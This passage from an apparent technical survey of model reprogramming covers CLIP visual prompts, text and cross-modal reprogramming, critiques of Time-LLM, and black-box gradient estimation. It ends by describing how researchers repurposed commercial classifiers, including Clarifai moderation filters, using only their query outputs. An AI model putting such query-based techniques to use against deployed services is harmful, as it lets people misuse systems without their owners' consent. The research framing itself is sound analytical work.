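The output mapping is therefore a list of sentences, which the text encoder turns into the weights of a linear classifier. This classifier is also a kind of probe, but its weights come from the class names and what CLIP learned about those words in training, not from target examples. A new class no longer has to use the label of something else, so a border doesn't have to make marigolds resemble oranges.

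Bahng and colleagues enlarged each picture to the full 224 by 224 pixels and added a learned border over its edges, 30 pixels wide, with 69,840 adjustable numbers. They trained one border per dataset, used a single wording for the sentences, and compared the results with zero-shot use, linear probes and full fine-tuning. The table lists the datasets in order of the border's gain over zero-shot use.

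| Dataset | Zero-shot | Learned border | Linear probe | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 5.1 | 88.4 | 65.4 | 95.7 |
| CLEVR (counting objects) | 20.2 | 81.4 | 66.0 | 94.4 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 40.0 | 96.4 | 95.3 | 97.9 |
| RESISC45 (aerial images) | 42.4 | 84.5 | 92.3 | 93.3 |
| DTD (textures) | 43.0 | 57.1 | 74.6 | 72.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 63.1 | 75.3 | 80.0 | 82.1 |
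| Flowers102 | 61.9 | 70.3 | 96.9 | 97.4 |
| UCF101 (human actions) | 59.9 | 66.1 | 83.3 | 80.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 89.0 | 94.2 | 95.0 | 95.8 |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 60.0 | 60.6 | 75.0 | 64.0 |
| Food101 | 79.8 | 78.9 | 84.6 | 80.5 |
| OxfordPets | 85.9 | 85.0 | 89.2 | 88.5 |
| Average | 54.2 | 78.2 | 83.1 | 86.9 |

The border averaged 78.2%, compared with 83.1% for the probe, but 84% of its total gain over zero-shot use came from four datasets: house numbers, object counting and the two collections of overhead images. On the other eight, the border added between five and six points on average and scored 11 points below the probe. On food and pets, it did slightly worse than zero-shot use.

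Bahng and colleagues found that borders tended to help more the less a dataset resembled ImageNet, which they used as a stand-in for CLIP's training data because those data are not public. Borders also helped more when the pictures in a dataset resembled one another, which makes sense because the method applies the same change to every picture. Satellite images of fields and rivers may all need roughly the same correction, but a single border is unlikely to suit both a kitchen and a mountain.

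The gain over zero-shot use is a poor measure of how much new ability a border gives the model, because the zero-shot score depends heavily on the wording. CLIP's zero-shot score on house numbers is 5.1%, which is worse than guessing among ten digits, but a probe on the same model gets 65.4%, so the image encoder does extract information about digits. On the satellite images, Bahng and colleagues tried various sentences and found that the border improved accuracy more when the sentences were worse, so part of the gain evidently comes from making up for badly chosen words.

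They also trained a "border" of a single pixel on the satellite images, which raised accuracy by three points. A coloured pixel has only three adjustable numbers, which can hardly hold a description of what a river looks like from above, so this small gain is best understood as elicitation. The same argument doesn't apply to the full border, which has room for a great deal of information that the house-number dataset's 73,257 labelled training pictures could supply.

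The border beat both the probe and fine-tuning on one of three tests where the training and test pictures came from different sources. After learning to detect tumours in tissue samples from some hospitals, it scored 89.8% on samples from others, compared with 84.9% for the probe and 83.3% for fine-tuning. It came last on the other two tests, which used camera-trap photographs of animals and satellite images of land use. Bahng and colleagues argue that a frozen model is less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the new data, but the probe also leaves the model frozen.

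CLIP's text labels may partly explain why it is so much easier to reprogram. With the same border but arbitrary labels, Bahng and colleagues got average accuracies of only 26% to 33% on three networks trained on pictures alone, although linear probes on those networks reached about 72%. The swapped cats and dogs suggest that the labels were much of the problem. But CLIP also differs in its training data and often in its design, and the design seems to matter a lot.

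*Attribute-based Visual Reprogramming for Vision-Language Models* (Cai, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested the same kind of border on five versions of CLIP, with 16 training pictures per class. On the two versions with convolutional image encoders, the border changed average accuracy by at most one percentage point from the zero-shot result. It added 9 and 12 points on two versions with vision transformers, which cut the picture into patches and let every patch influence every other. On the largest transformer, ViT-L/14, it lowered accuracy from 68.7% to 61.1%. Neither class names nor a larger size is therefore enough to make a model easy to reprogram.

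### Choosing the words

CLIP still requires a choice of mapping, because a class can be described in many ways. Chen and colleagues combined each class name with 81 sentence templates, such as "a close-up photo of a ...", and treated every sentence as if it were an original label. The 102 flower classes produced 8,262 sentences. Iterative mapping picked the best sentence for each class during training of the border. Accuracy rose from 70.0% to 83.7% on flowers and from 56.8% to 63.9% on textures. On most of the other nine datasets, the gain was about a percentage point or less.

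Cai and colleagues repeated the comparison for their paper on probabilistic mapping and found a smaller effect. Using one sentence per class raised accuracy on flowers from 70.5% to 75.5% but slightly lowered the average over twelve datasets, from 77.9% to 77.7%. Weighting many sentences by the counting method brought the average to 79.3%. The choice of mapping makes a difference of one or two points on CLIP, compared with almost 20 on ResNet-18, as one would expect if using the class names had already achieved most of the matching.

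A change of template says nothing about what a class looks like. In their work on attributes, Cai and colleagues had the language model GPT-3.5 write several descriptions of each class. Some give features that are common in the class, and others give features that set it apart, such as the spherical shape of a globe thistle. For each picture and class, the method averages CLIP's scores for the three closest descriptions of each kind, and it selects them afresh in every pass as the border changes. These are the results on the version of CLIP called ViT-B/16, with 16 training pictures per class:

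| Method | Flowers102 | EuroSAT | ImageNet | Food101 | Average of twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class names, no border | 65.5 | 38.7 | 64.2 | 84.4 | 61.7 |
| Descriptions, no border | 81.6 | 50.8 | 69.3 | 86.5 | 68.2 |
| Class names, border over the picture | 82.5 | 91.2 | 64.2 | 82.3 | 73.5 |
| Class names, border around the picture | 85.9 | 93.4 | 66.0 | 85.2 | 75.7 |
| Descriptions, border around the picture | 92.9 | 93.8 | 69.4 | 85.9 | 77.7 |

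Descriptions alone added 6.5 points on average, without any training pictures. For ImageNet they accounted for nearly all of the improvement, and for food they did better without a border than with one, perhaps because adding a border means shrinking the picture. For satellite images, the border added more than 40 points, while the descriptions helped moderately on their own but made little difference once there was a border.

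This adds a third possible source of the skill, besides the frozen network and the target labels. GPT-3.5 supplied the knowledge of what a globe thistle looks like, and CLIP only had to connect the words with the picture. A good score on flowers therefore doesn't mean that CLIP already associated the name with that appearance.

### Changing the input differently for different pictures

If one border can't suit a varied dataset, the border could instead vary from picture to picture. *Sample-specific Masks for Visual Reprogramming-based Prompting* (Cai, Ye and colleagues, 2024) begins with three pictures of cats and a learned pattern that could cover all of the picture, a medium-sized part or only a narrow part. The network was most confident about an Abyssinian with the full pattern, a Sphynx with the medium one and a Bengal with the narrow one. With a single mask for the whole dataset, training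 also raised the loss on many individual pictures, even as it lowered the average. Fine-tuning the whole network did not cause these increases.

Their method keeps one shared pattern δ but adjusts its strength for each picture:

g(x) = r(x) + δ ⊙ m(r(x))

Here r enlarges the picture to the size the network expects, and m is a small convolutional network that computes a mask from the enlarged picture, with separate values for red, green and blue at each position. To save computation, m can produce a coarser mask, and the method then copies each value across a square block of pixels. Gradient descent trains δ and m together. The researchers report better accuracy than with shared masks on both convolutional networks and vision transformers.

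They also prove that the best system of this kind fits the task at least as well as the best one with a shared mask. The proof relies on the shared mask being a special case of this larger family. The same argument applies to almost any extra freedom given to g, and it doesn't guarantee higher accuracy on new pictures when training data are limited.

The original frame was the same around every digit, so it couldn't carry information about which digit was shown. A mask generator takes the image as input, so in principle it could classify the image by itself and encode the answer in the mask. The generator is deliberately small, which limits how much of the classification it can do, but a high score no longer rules this out. Testing for it would require training a classifier of the same size directly on the task and measuring its accuracy.

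In *Understanding Model Reprogramming for CLIP via Decoupling Visual Prompts*, Cai, Ye and colleagues (2025) add capacity without letting g depend on the picture. They noticed that a single border trained on all the descriptions of a class could improve the match with some and worsen it with others. For one picture of an artichoke, the border brought CLIP's image vector closer to the description of the petals' colour but further from that of the stem and leaves. So they trained three borders, each with its own group of descriptions. In one version, a language model names three aspects that matter for the task, such as the shape and colour of the petals, and writes descriptions for each. In another, a standard clustering method sorts existing descriptions into groups. CLIP processes the picture once with each border, and a weight table, computed by counting as in probabilistic mapping, combines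 the scores.

With 16 training pictures per class on ViT-B/16, this method averaged 80.1% accuracy over 11 datasets, compared with 78.5% for the single border with descriptions. Accuracy improved most on finer distinctions, rising from 68.3% to 72.5% on car models, from 36.6% to 40.3% on aircraft and from 92.9% to 95.4% on flowers. On food it fell slightly, from 85.9% to 85.6%. When Cai and colleagues added more borders without dividing up the descriptions, accuracy sometimes fell, probably through overfitting.

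They also removed the parts of the method one at a time. Using one border instead of three lowered the average by 1.4 points, and dropping the weight table lowered it by 0.7. Without any learned border, the average fell from 80.1% to 67.0%. Half of that loss came from the two datasets of overhead images. EuroSAT dropped from 93.9% to 45.9% and RESISC45 from 84.6% to 60.3%. On pets, the border added less than two points. Three years of better mappings and borders had raised the scores, but the learned pixels still helped mainly on images unlike ordinary photographs.

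These scores are not directly comparable with those of the probes and fine-tuned models of Bahng and colleagues, who used the full training sets and another version of CLIP. On flowers, at least, the method seems to have caught up with the probe. The plain border of 2022 scored 70.3% against the probe's 96.9%, while three borders with descriptions reached 95.4% from only 16 pictures per class. A large part of that came from the descriptions, which reached 81.6% without any border on the same version of CLIP. The system still got six out of ten aircraft wrong, even with three borders and descriptions written for the purpose.

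## Text classifiers and transfer between kinds of data

A learned border works on pictures because pixel values can be changed in small steps. A text classifier instead receives a list of tokens, which may be words or single characters, and each token's number is only its place in a vocabulary list. If "good" is number 412 and "goose" is number 413, adding 1 to 412 turns "good" into "goose", while adding 0.01 gives a number that matches no token. The network converts each token into a vector, called its embedding, and soft prompts consist of such vectors, but a customer who can only submit text cannot change them.

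### Replacing the words

In *Adversarial Reprogramming of Text Classification Neural Networks*, Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues (2018) therefore replaced the additive program of Elsayed and colleagues with one that translates the target text, token by token, into the frozen network's vocabulary. A dictionary with one fixed replacement for each token did much worse, so they let the replacement also depend on the two tokens before and the two after.

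Suppose the network sorts English questions by the kind of answer they want, such as a person, a place or a number, and the target task is to tell which language a surname comes from. To replace the "r" in "Murphy", the program looks at the five letters "Murph". Its table θ holds a list of scores for every letter at each of the five places, with one score in each list for every word the question classifier knows. The program adds up the five lists that apply and turns the total into probabilities:

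h(i) = θ[1, t(i−2)] + θ[2, t(i−1)] + θ[3, t(i)] + θ[4, t(i+1)] + θ[5, t(i+2)]

π(i) = softmax(h(i))

Here t(i) is the i-th letter of the surname. The program replaces each letter with a word drawn according to the probabilities π(i). A fixed output mapping then translates the network's answer, so that "location" means Scottish and "human" means Portuguese.

Drawing a word is a jump from one list entry to another, so ordinary backpropagation can't get past it. With access to the network's weights, Neekhara and colleagues used a smooth substitute called Gumbel-Softmax, which gives each word n a share

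g(n) = exp((log π(n) + u(n)) / τ) / Σ exp((log π(m) + u(m)) / τ)

where the sum runs over all words m, u is random noise and τ is a temperature. The network receives a blend of all the words in these shares. At a high temperature the blend is nearly even, and at a low one a single word has almost all the weight. Lowering τ during training gradually turns the blend into a word, and the gradient can pass through it all the way.

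Without the weights, they used REINFORCE, which needs only the label the network gives. The program draws a whole replacement text s, and the reward R is +1 if the network's label is correct and −1 if it is wrong. The update is

θ ← θ + α R Σ ∇ log π(i)(s(i))

with a small step size α and a sum over all positions i. It makes the drawn words more likely after a correct answer and less likely after a wrong one.

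The researchers tried an LSTM, which reads one token at a time and keeps a running memory; a bidirectional LSTM, which also reads backwards; and a convolutional network. The table gives test accuracies in per cent, first for training with gradients and then for training without them.

| Source task | Target task | LSTM | Bidirectional LSTM | Convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Surnames, 5 languages | 97.0 / 81.0 | 99.7 / 93.5 | 99.2 / 88.9 |
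| Questions | Arabic tweets, positive or negative | 87.5 / 73.5 | 83.5 / 81.8 | 87.3 / 82.3 |
| Surnames, 18 languages | Questions, 6 kinds | 95.2 / 68.6 | 97.2 / 95.0 | 97.6 / 71.0 |
| Surnames, 18 languages | Arabic tweets | 84.8 / 83.0 | 84.3 / 78.8 | 86.5 / 80.8 |
| English film reviews | Arabic tweets | 88.3 / 80.8 | 86.8 / 83.3 | 87.0 / 84.0 |

The best scores come within a point of those from the same kinds of network trained from scratch, which were 99.9% on surnames, 98.3% on questions and 88.8% on tweets. Training on surnames can hardly have given a classifier any information about the mood of Arabic tweets, so the information about that task had to come from the 1,600 labelled tweets. The program is easily large enough to store it. Its size is five times the product of the two vocabulary sizes, or 397,650 numbers for surnames on the question classifier (5 × 66 × 1,205) and about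 5.8 million for tweets on the same network.

The word-replacing program can adapt its output to each example, unlike the frame around a digit, and that output suggests that the program did some of the classifying. It turned "Henriques" and "Ferreiro" each into gibberish that contained the word "Who" twice, and the network classified both as "human", the label for Portuguese. "Murphy" became a string that included "world" and "city". The program had apparently learned which letter patterns are typical of a language, and it produced words that the network already associated with the right label.

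To measure how much such a program could do alone, Neekhara and colleagues trained a one-layer convolutional classifier that used the same five-token windows and averaged the results. It got 71.5% on surnames, 83.8% on questions and 74.8% on tweets, well below the scores reprogramming reached with gradients. They concluded that reprogramming exploits what the network has learned. The gap probably overstates how much the network contributes, because the baseline goes from tokens to class scores in one step, while the program first selects among all the tokens the network knows (1,205 for the question classifier) at each position, much like an extra hidden layer. A fairer test would keep the program, discard the network and train a simple classifier on the replacement tokens. The researchers also tried networks with random weights, which did worse in all 15 pairings, by 3 to 67 points.

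### Words and DNA as pictures

Image classifiers can also process text if it is first converted into an image. In *Cross-modal Adversarial Reprogramming*, Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues (2021) gave each token a small square of learned colours and laid the squares side by side, row after row, in an image of 384 by 384 pixels. Training changes only the squares. Each target class is assigned ten ImageNet labels, and the class's score is the highest score among those labels.

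A square 16 pixels wide contains 768 numbers, so a program for a vocabulary of 10,000 words would need 7.7 million. DNA has only four letters, so the program for sequences of 500 letters has about 3,000 numbers. Sequences of 60 letters leave room for squares 48 pixels wide, which increases the program to about 28,000 numbers.

The researchers used three convolutional networks and a vision transformer, all trained on ImageNet. They compared them with classifiers trained from scratch on each task, including a bidirectional LSTM and a linear classifier that only counts words (or DNA letters), giving more weight to rare ones. These are the test accuracies in per cent for one of the convolutional networks, ResNet-50:

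| Task | Reprogrammed ResNet-50 | LSTM from scratch | Counting single tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews, positive or negative | 93.3 | 95.9 | 92.5 |
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 85.6 | 89.4 | 88.5 |
| News, 4 topics | 89.9 | 91.5 | 90.9 |
| Encyclopedia entries, 14 topics | 96.3 | 97.8 | 97.1 |
| DNA: splice junctions, 3 classes | 94.5 | 93.3 | 51.4 |
| DNA: histone binding, 2 classes | 78.2 | 86.8 | 75.7 |

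The text results are weak evidence that the image network understood anything. Counting words outperformed it on three of the four tasks. The learned squares can work like a word count, because the square for "awful" can push the network towards the negative labels and the square for "superb" can push it towards the positive ones. The frozen network may then need to do little more than add up these pushes. To check for this, the researchers averaged each text's learned token vectors and trained a linear layer on the average, without the image network. This classifier ignores word order, so it is another form of word counting.

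Splice junctions are the places in a gene where a coding stretch meets a non-coding one, and finding them depends on the order of the letters. A classifier using counts of single letters scored 51.4%, and one using counts of short runs of up to three letters scored 72.2%. ResNet-50 reached 94.5% and the vision transformer 95.3%, both better than the LSTM trained from scratch. Each DNA letter has the same square wherever it occurs, so the frozen network must have detected the patterns of neighbouring letters. Training on photographs may not have been necessary for this, since Inception V3 with random weights scored 91.2%, although the other two convolutional designs fell to about 50% with random weights.

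In another experiment, Neekhara and colleagues used only three ImageNet probabilities and trained a linear layer to turn them into scores for the 14 encyclopedia topics. The layer could distinguish more than three topics because it used combinations of the probabilities. The vision transformer still got 96.3% right, and ResNet-50 got 83.2%.

### Sensor readings as speech

Speech recordings, heart traces and engine vibration measurements are all long series of numbers. *Voice2Series* (Yang, Tsai and Chen, 2021) used this similarity to classify time series with a frozen network that recognises 35 spoken words. The method is a one-dimensional version of the original frame. It places one or more copies of the series in a one-second clip and fills the rest with about 16,000 learned numbers. Each target class is assigned an equal number of spoken words at random, and its score is the average probability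 of those words.

The frozen network had only about 200,000 weights, which was small even for 2021. On 30 datasets from a standard archive, the reprogrammed network beat the best published result on 13, matched it on six and did worse on 11. Its mean accuracy was 89.4%, compared with 88.0% for the best published results, which came from different methods on different datasets. Some of the training sets were very small, including one with only 20 examples, on which reprogramming matched the published accuracy of 96.0%.

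Yang and colleagues reported the best result among 50 combinations of settings for each dataset, which may overstate how well the method works. Their other baseline was fine-tuning the same speech network, and its mean accuracy of 57.6% makes reprogramming look far better. They attribute the low score to the shortage of training data, but fine-tuning got 9.5% on a dataset with seven classes, where guessing would get about 14%. A baseline that does worse than guessing has probably failed to train, so it is a poor measure of how well fine-tuning can work.

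The comparison among frozen networks is more informative. The learned numbers, like the frame around a digit, can't be used to distinguish one example from another, and changing the frozen network had a large effect on accuracy. When a network of the same design had been trained on other recordings, such as street scenes or environmental sounds, mean accuracy fell to between 81% and 84%. With a network of 62 million weights, about 300 times as many, it fell to between 63% and 67%. Yang and colleagues also proved an upper limit on the error, which depends partly on how closely the network's internal representations of the altered series resemble those of speech.

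### Proteins as English

Proteins are chains of amino acids, of which there are 20 kinds, so one can write a protein as a string over a 20-letter alphabet. Vinod, Chen and Das (2023), in *Reprogramming Pretrained Language Models for Protein Sequence Representation Learning*, fed such strings to BERT, a language model with 110 million weights that had learned from English text and then from a task such as telling positive from negative sentences. Each amino acid becomes a weighted mixture of a few English word embeddings:

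V_T = Θ V_S

The rows of V_S are BERT's word embeddings, and the 20 rows of V_T are the new embeddings for amino acids. Training changes only the weights Θ. The output mapping is arbitrary, with "positive" standing for toxic and "negative" for harmless.

With BERT's usual vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens, Θ has about 600,000 entries, most of them zero. But the network receives only 20 vectors of 768 numbers each, so the program amounts to 15,360 numbers. Vinod and colleagues compared the reprogrammed network with models pretrained on 1.7 to 31 million protein sequences, and with LSTMs trained from scratch on the labelled examples. The stability scores are correlations, and most of the others are accuracies.

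| Task | Reprogrammed BERT | Model trained on proteins | LSTM from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secondary structure | 0.841 | 0.801 | 0.623 |
| Stability | 0.849 | 0.738 | 0.660 |
| Homology | 0.241 | 0.265 | 0.245 |
| Solubility | 0.943 | 0.872 | 0.856 |
| Antimicrobial or not | 0.900 | 0.883 | 0.874 |
| Toxic or not | 0.961 | 0.937 | 0.689 |

On a seventh task, antibody binding, reprogramming scored 0.946 and a simple statistical classifier 0.928.

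These figures need caution as evidence for the remarkable claim that a language model trained only on English beats models trained on millions of proteins. The paper's text claims an improvement on every task, but its table shows reprogramming in last place on homology. The LSTM scores 0.689 on toxicity, which is lower than the 0.82 one gets by always giving the more common answer. In another set of results in the supplement, with the same number of training examples, the order on toxicity is reversed, with the LSTM at 93.7% and reprogrammed BERT at 89.3%. The paper also claims that its method is up to 100,000 times more "data-efficient", but this figure counts only protein sequences and leaves out all the English text BERT was trained on.

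As with DNA, each amino acid has the same vector wherever it occurs, so the system can use the order of the amino acids only if BERT combines information from different positions. Testing whether learning English helped BERT do this would require a comparison with an untrained BERT.

### Forecasting with a frozen language model

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Time-LLM*, reprogrammed a much larger model, the 7-billion-weight language model Llama, to forecast series such as traffic, electricity use and influenza cases. Their system cuts the last 512 readings into short patches and turns each patch into a vector. A trained attention layer then rebuilds each patch as a weighted mix of "text prototypes", which are themselves learned mixtures of Llama's word embeddings. A written prompt placed before the patches describes the dataset, the task and statistics of the series, such as its trend.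 Llama processes the prompt and the patches, and a trained linear layer turns its output vectors into a forecast of the next 96 to 720 readings.

The trained parts have fewer than 6.6 million parameters, about 0.2% of the total. On eight standard datasets, the system's mean squared error (the average squared difference between forecast and outcome) was 12% lower than that of GPT4TS, an earlier system that adapted the language model GPT-2, but only 1.4% lower than that of PatchTST, a specialised transformer trained from scratch. With a tenth of the training data, its error was more than 8% lower than PatchTST's. Jin and colleagues attributed these results to Llama's knowledge and reasoning, although they also wrote that language models do not naturally learn to interpret time series during training.

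Their evidence for Llama's contribution was indirect. Keeping only the first 8 of its 32 layers made forecasts 14.5% worse, and replacing it with GPT-2 made them worse by a similar amount. They also ran the system without any language model, but reported only its size, memory use and speed, not its accuracy.

That missing figure matters because the trained parts of Time-LLM could make forecasts on their own. In the formula h(f(g(x))), g contains an attention layer that processes the series, and h is a linear layer that can combine all of its inputs. One can test whether the frozen model f contributes to the forecasts by removing it, retraining g and h, and comparing h(g(x)) with the full system. Retraining is necessary because the original g and h have adapted to f and would probably fail once f is removed, even if f had only been passing information along.

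If removing f doesn't lower accuracy, the full system's score is not evidence that f has the skill. The frozen model might still have it, but the system didn't depend on it. If accuracy falls, f contributed something, though perhaps only extra computation. Replacing f with a network of the same design but random weights helps to show whether it was more than that.

### What happened without the language model

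Tan, Merrill and colleagues (2024) ran this test in *Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?* on Time-LLM and two systems built on GPT-2, OneFitsAll (another name for GPT4TS) and CALF. The two GPT-2 systems also train a few of the language model's own parameters. The researchers removed the language model or replaced it with either a single attention layer or a single transformer block, which is an attention layer followed by a small network. They trained any new layer together with the rest of the system. The table gives Time-LLM's mean squared errors, where lower is better. The first two columns of figures are the ones Jin and colleagues published.

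| Dataset | PatchTST, published | Time-LLM, published | Time-LLM, rerun | Model removed | Attention layer instead | Transformer block instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 (transformers, hourly) | 0.413 | 0.408 | 0.417 | 0.405 | 0.422 | 0.429 |
| ETTh2 (transformers, hourly) | 0.330 | 0.334 | 0.360 | 0.345 | 0.353 | 0.359 |
| ETTm1 (transformers, 15 minutes) | 0.351 | 0.329 | 0.356 | 0.350 | 0.356 | 0.359 |
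| ETTm2 (transformers, 15 minutes) | 0.255 | 0.251 | 0.260 | 0.252 | 0.259 | 0.253 |
| Influenza | 1.443 | 1.435 | 2.017 | 1.956 | 1.789 | 1.795 |
| Weather | 0.225 | 0.225 | 0.243 | 0.243 | 0.224 | 0.226 |
| Traffic | 0.390 | 0.388 | 0.421 | 0.428 | 0.416 | 0.416 |
| Electricity use | 0.161 | 0.158 | 0.164 | 0.171 | 0.167 | 0.161 |

(The transformers in the first four rows are electrical ones.)

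Tan and colleagues used five further datasets and a second measure of error, giving 26 comparisons for each system. Time-LLM did worse than at least one of the three simpler versions in all 26, CALF in 22 and OneFitsAll in 19. Training Time-LLM on the weather data took 3,003 minutes, while the simpler versions took about two.

The count of 26 out of 26 includes every comparison in which at least one of three simpler versions beat Time-LLM. The version that only removed the language model won 16 comparisons, tied one and lost nine. That is still a bad result for a model with billions of weights, but it is closer to an even split than to a loss in every comparison.

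A more serious objection is that the rerun's squared error was higher than the published figure on all eight shared datasets, by 41% for influenza. Using the published figures, Time-LLM beats every simpler version on six of the eight, so part of the dispute is about tuning. But PatchTST, which contains no language model, comes within a few per cent of the published Time-LLM figures on most datasets and beats them on one. Even if one accepts the original numbers, Llama added little when the models had full training data.

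Tan and colleagues also evidently removed most of the trained input layers along with Llama, which is more than the description suggests. Their version has about 0.2 million parameters, whereas Jin and colleagues counted 6.4 million in their system without Llama for the same dataset and forecast length. This makes the simpler version's success more striking, but the comparison therefore measures more than Llama's contribution.

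Tan and colleagues tested the value of language training separately, on CALF. A GPT-2 that they trained on the time series from random weights performed best in eight of 16 comparisons, and the usual pretrained and adapted version in three. But when GPT-2 was frozen in both cases, which is the comparison closest to reprogramming, pretrained weights beat random ones in 14 of the 16, though never by much more than 3%. Learning from text seems to have made the frozen network slightly more useful for forecasting.

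With a tenth of the training data, removing the language model from CALF nearly always helped. Time-LLM's published results beat those of the version without Llama in about half of the comparisons, but on the two hourly transformer datasets Time-LLM's squared error was about 10% lower. Tan and colleagues also shuffled the input readings, expecting a system that models sequences to lose more accuracy than one that doesn't. On hourly transformer data, shuffling everything raised the error by 52% for Time-LLM and 56% for the version without Llama. But on influenza the increases were 99% and 77%, which doesn't fit their conclusion that the language model makes no difference to how the system uses order.

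### Later tests

Researchers have since repeated these tests on newer systems, with mixed results. *Discrete Prototypical Memories for Federated Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) supports Tan and colleagues. In a forecasting system that several parties train together without pooling their data, replacing the frozen GPT-2 with small trained layers lowered the error in 20 of 28 cases. *Context-Aware Probabilistic Modeling with LLM for Multimodal Time Series Forecasting* (2025) ran the removal and random-weight tests on its own system, which combines time series with text, and the results favoured the language model.

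*Rethinking the Role of LLMs in Time Series Forecasting* (2026) compared pretrained weights, random weights and no language model. In a design it calls pre-alignment, pretrained weights beat random ones on all ten datasets from familiar domains and all seven from new ones. But random weights did worse than no language model on all 17. A frozen random network can scramble the signal and make forecasting harder, so beating one doesn't prove that a pretrained model is better than no language model. In the other design, post-alignment, pretrained weights won on 12 of the 17. The paper concludes that both the language training and the additional computation contribute.

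Language models also seem to help forecast chaotic systems, where tiny differences at the start can greatly change what happens later. In *Predicting the Unpredictable* (2026), pretrained GPT-2 blocks generally forecast these systems better than a transformer of the same depth and width that started from random weights. Larger language models were not consistently better than GPT-2, which makes it seem unlikely that the forecasts rely on general knowledge or reasoning.

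*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, calls the evidence mixed and lists what a decisive test would have to hold fixed, including the datasets, preprocessing and tuning effort. The survey notes that removing the language model while also changing the layers around it evaluates a different system. By that standard, the test on Time-LLM was not decisive.

The choice of test data may explain some of the disagreement. *LLMODE* (2026) used a frozen language model to forecast readings across many regions, and compared it with a six-layer transformer that started from random weights. The transformer's errors were 2% to 5% higher than the language model's in regions that had appeared in the training data, depending on the measure, and 16% to 32% higher in new regions. The trained layers can learn familiar regions from labelled data, which leaves the language model little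 to add, so a removal test on those regions alone would have missed most of its contribution.

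## Learning the input when the network's gradients are hidden

Elsayed and colleagues feared that customers might reprogram online services, but a customer sees only a service's answers, not the weights that backpropagation needs. Neekhara and colleagues later used reinforcement learning to train word-replacing programs from a text classifier's labels alone. Images allow a more direct method. Because pixel values can change in small steps, one can change the program slightly and see whether the loss goes up or down.

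### Estimating the gradient by trial

For the small network with one adjustable number p, two runs are enough to estimate the slope of the loss. Subtracting the loss at p = 0 from the loss at p = 0.01 and dividing the difference by 0.01 gives approximately the slope.

A frame has too many numbers to try one at a time, so the method changes them all at once. Write W for the program's d adjustable numbers, f(W) for the loss, and U for a random direction, a list of d numbers whose squares add up to 1. With a small step β,

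(f(W + βU) − f(W)) / β ≈ ∇f(W) · U

where ∇f(W) is the gradient. The result is a single number, the slope in the direction U. Multiplying it by U gives the part of the gradient that lies along U. Averaged over all random directions, this part equals 1/d of the gradient, because the square of each entry of U averages 1/d and the product of two different entries averages zero. Multiplying by d corrects for this:

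g = d × (f(W + βU) − f(W)) / β × U

Suppose two adjustable numbers have true slopes of 3 and 4. The direction (1, 0) gives the estimate 2 × 3 × (1, 0) = (6, 0), and the direction (0, 1) gives (0, 8). Both estimates are wrong, but their average is the true gradient, (3, 4). In practice, one averages the estimates from q random directions to get ḡ, then takes an ordinary gradient descent step, W ← W − αḡ, where α is the step size.

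Each training example needs one run with the current program and one for every direction, so the total is

queries = steps × examples per step × (q + 1).

With 20 examples per step and 25 directions, each step takes 520 queries. The average squared error of the gradient estimate is (d − 1)/q times the squared length of the gradient. For a frame of d = 148,203 numbers and q = 25 directions, the typical error is about 77 times as long as the gradient. Training can still work because the errors point in random directions and partly cancel over many small steps, while the useful part adds up.

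The method also needs the service to return confidence scores. If it returns only the top label, a tiny change to the program usually changes no label, so the measured slope is zero. *On the Learnability of Model Reprogramming* (Ye, Chen and Liu, 2026) analyses services that return only labels. It bounds the number of answer patterns a system can produce by multiplying the number of original label patterns the input program can reach by the number of ways the output mapping can relabel any one of them. In the small network, p reaches six patterns and the label swap offers two relabellings, so the bound is 12, while the true number is eight. The smaller this product, the fewer examples are needed to find nearly the best program of that kind. But even the best program may perform poorly. If a service has only two labels, for example, no input program can make those labels distinguish five grades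 of a disease.

### Three medical tasks

Tsai, Chen and Ho (2020), in *Transfer Learning without Knowing*, used this estimate to train frames for ImageNet classifiers and called the method black-box adversarial reprogramming (BAR). They assigned each new class several ImageNet labels, chosen by counting the network's predictions, and averaged those labels' scores to get the class's score.

The autism task used brain scans of 1,034 people, 503 of whom had autism. The researchers turned each scan into a 200-by-200 picture of the correlations in activity between pairs of brain regions. The second task, grading the eye disease diabetic retinopathy on a five-point scale, used 5,400 photographs of retinas, 2,400 of them for testing. The third task, melanoma detection, was to tell apart seven kinds of skin lesion. The researchers drew 7,800 training pictures and 780 test pictures from a collection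 of 10,015. The table gives test accuracies in per cent.

| Task | Network | Trained from scratch | Fine-tuned | Reprogrammed with gradients | BAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autism | ResNet 50 | 51.6 | 52.9 | 73.0 | 70.3 |
| Autism | Inception V3 | 50.2 | 52.1 | 72.3 | 70.1 |
| Retinopathy | ResNet 50 | 73.4 | 76.6 | 80.5 | 79.3 |
| Retinopathy | Inception V3 | 72.1 | 74.2 | 76.4 | 74.3 |
| Retinopathy | DenseNet 121 | 67.2 | 71.3 | 75.2 | 72.3 |
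| Melanoma | ResNet 50 | 72.1 | 76.9 | 82.1 | 81.7 |
| Melanoma | Inception V3 | 70.9 | 68.6 | 82.0 | 80.2 |
| Melanoma | DenseNet 121 | 70.2 | 68.9 | 80.8 | 78.3 |

Doing without gradients lowered accuracy by less than three points everywhere, which is impressive given how noisy the estimates are. BAR also beat fine-tuning in all eight rows, but the fine-tuned networks look badly trained. On melanoma, two of them did worse than networks trained from scratch. Tsai and colleagues cite a fine-tuned DenseNet that reached 78.65% on melanoma, almost ten points more than theirs, and a fine-tuned ResNet 50 that reached 81.36% on retinopathy, more than BAR. Both were trained with specially designed distortions of the pictures, which Tsai and colleagues left out of all their runs.

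Accuracy can also overstate how well a classifier performs when one class dominates. About 70% of the skin pictures belong to a single class. If the test pictures have the same imbalance, a classifier that always chose that class would be as accurate as the weaker networks in the table. Tsai and colleagues don't report class shares for the retinopathy grades.

### Reprogramming commercial services

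Tsai and colleagues then tried BAR on services whose networks they couldn't inspect. The company Clarifai provided a two-label filter for indecent pictures and a five-label moderation filter for categories such as gore and drugs. Microsoft's Custom Vision service trained the third network for them, a traffic-sign classifier with 43 labels.

| Service | New task | Directions (q) | Queries | Accuracy (%) | Cost |
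|---|---|---|---|---|---|
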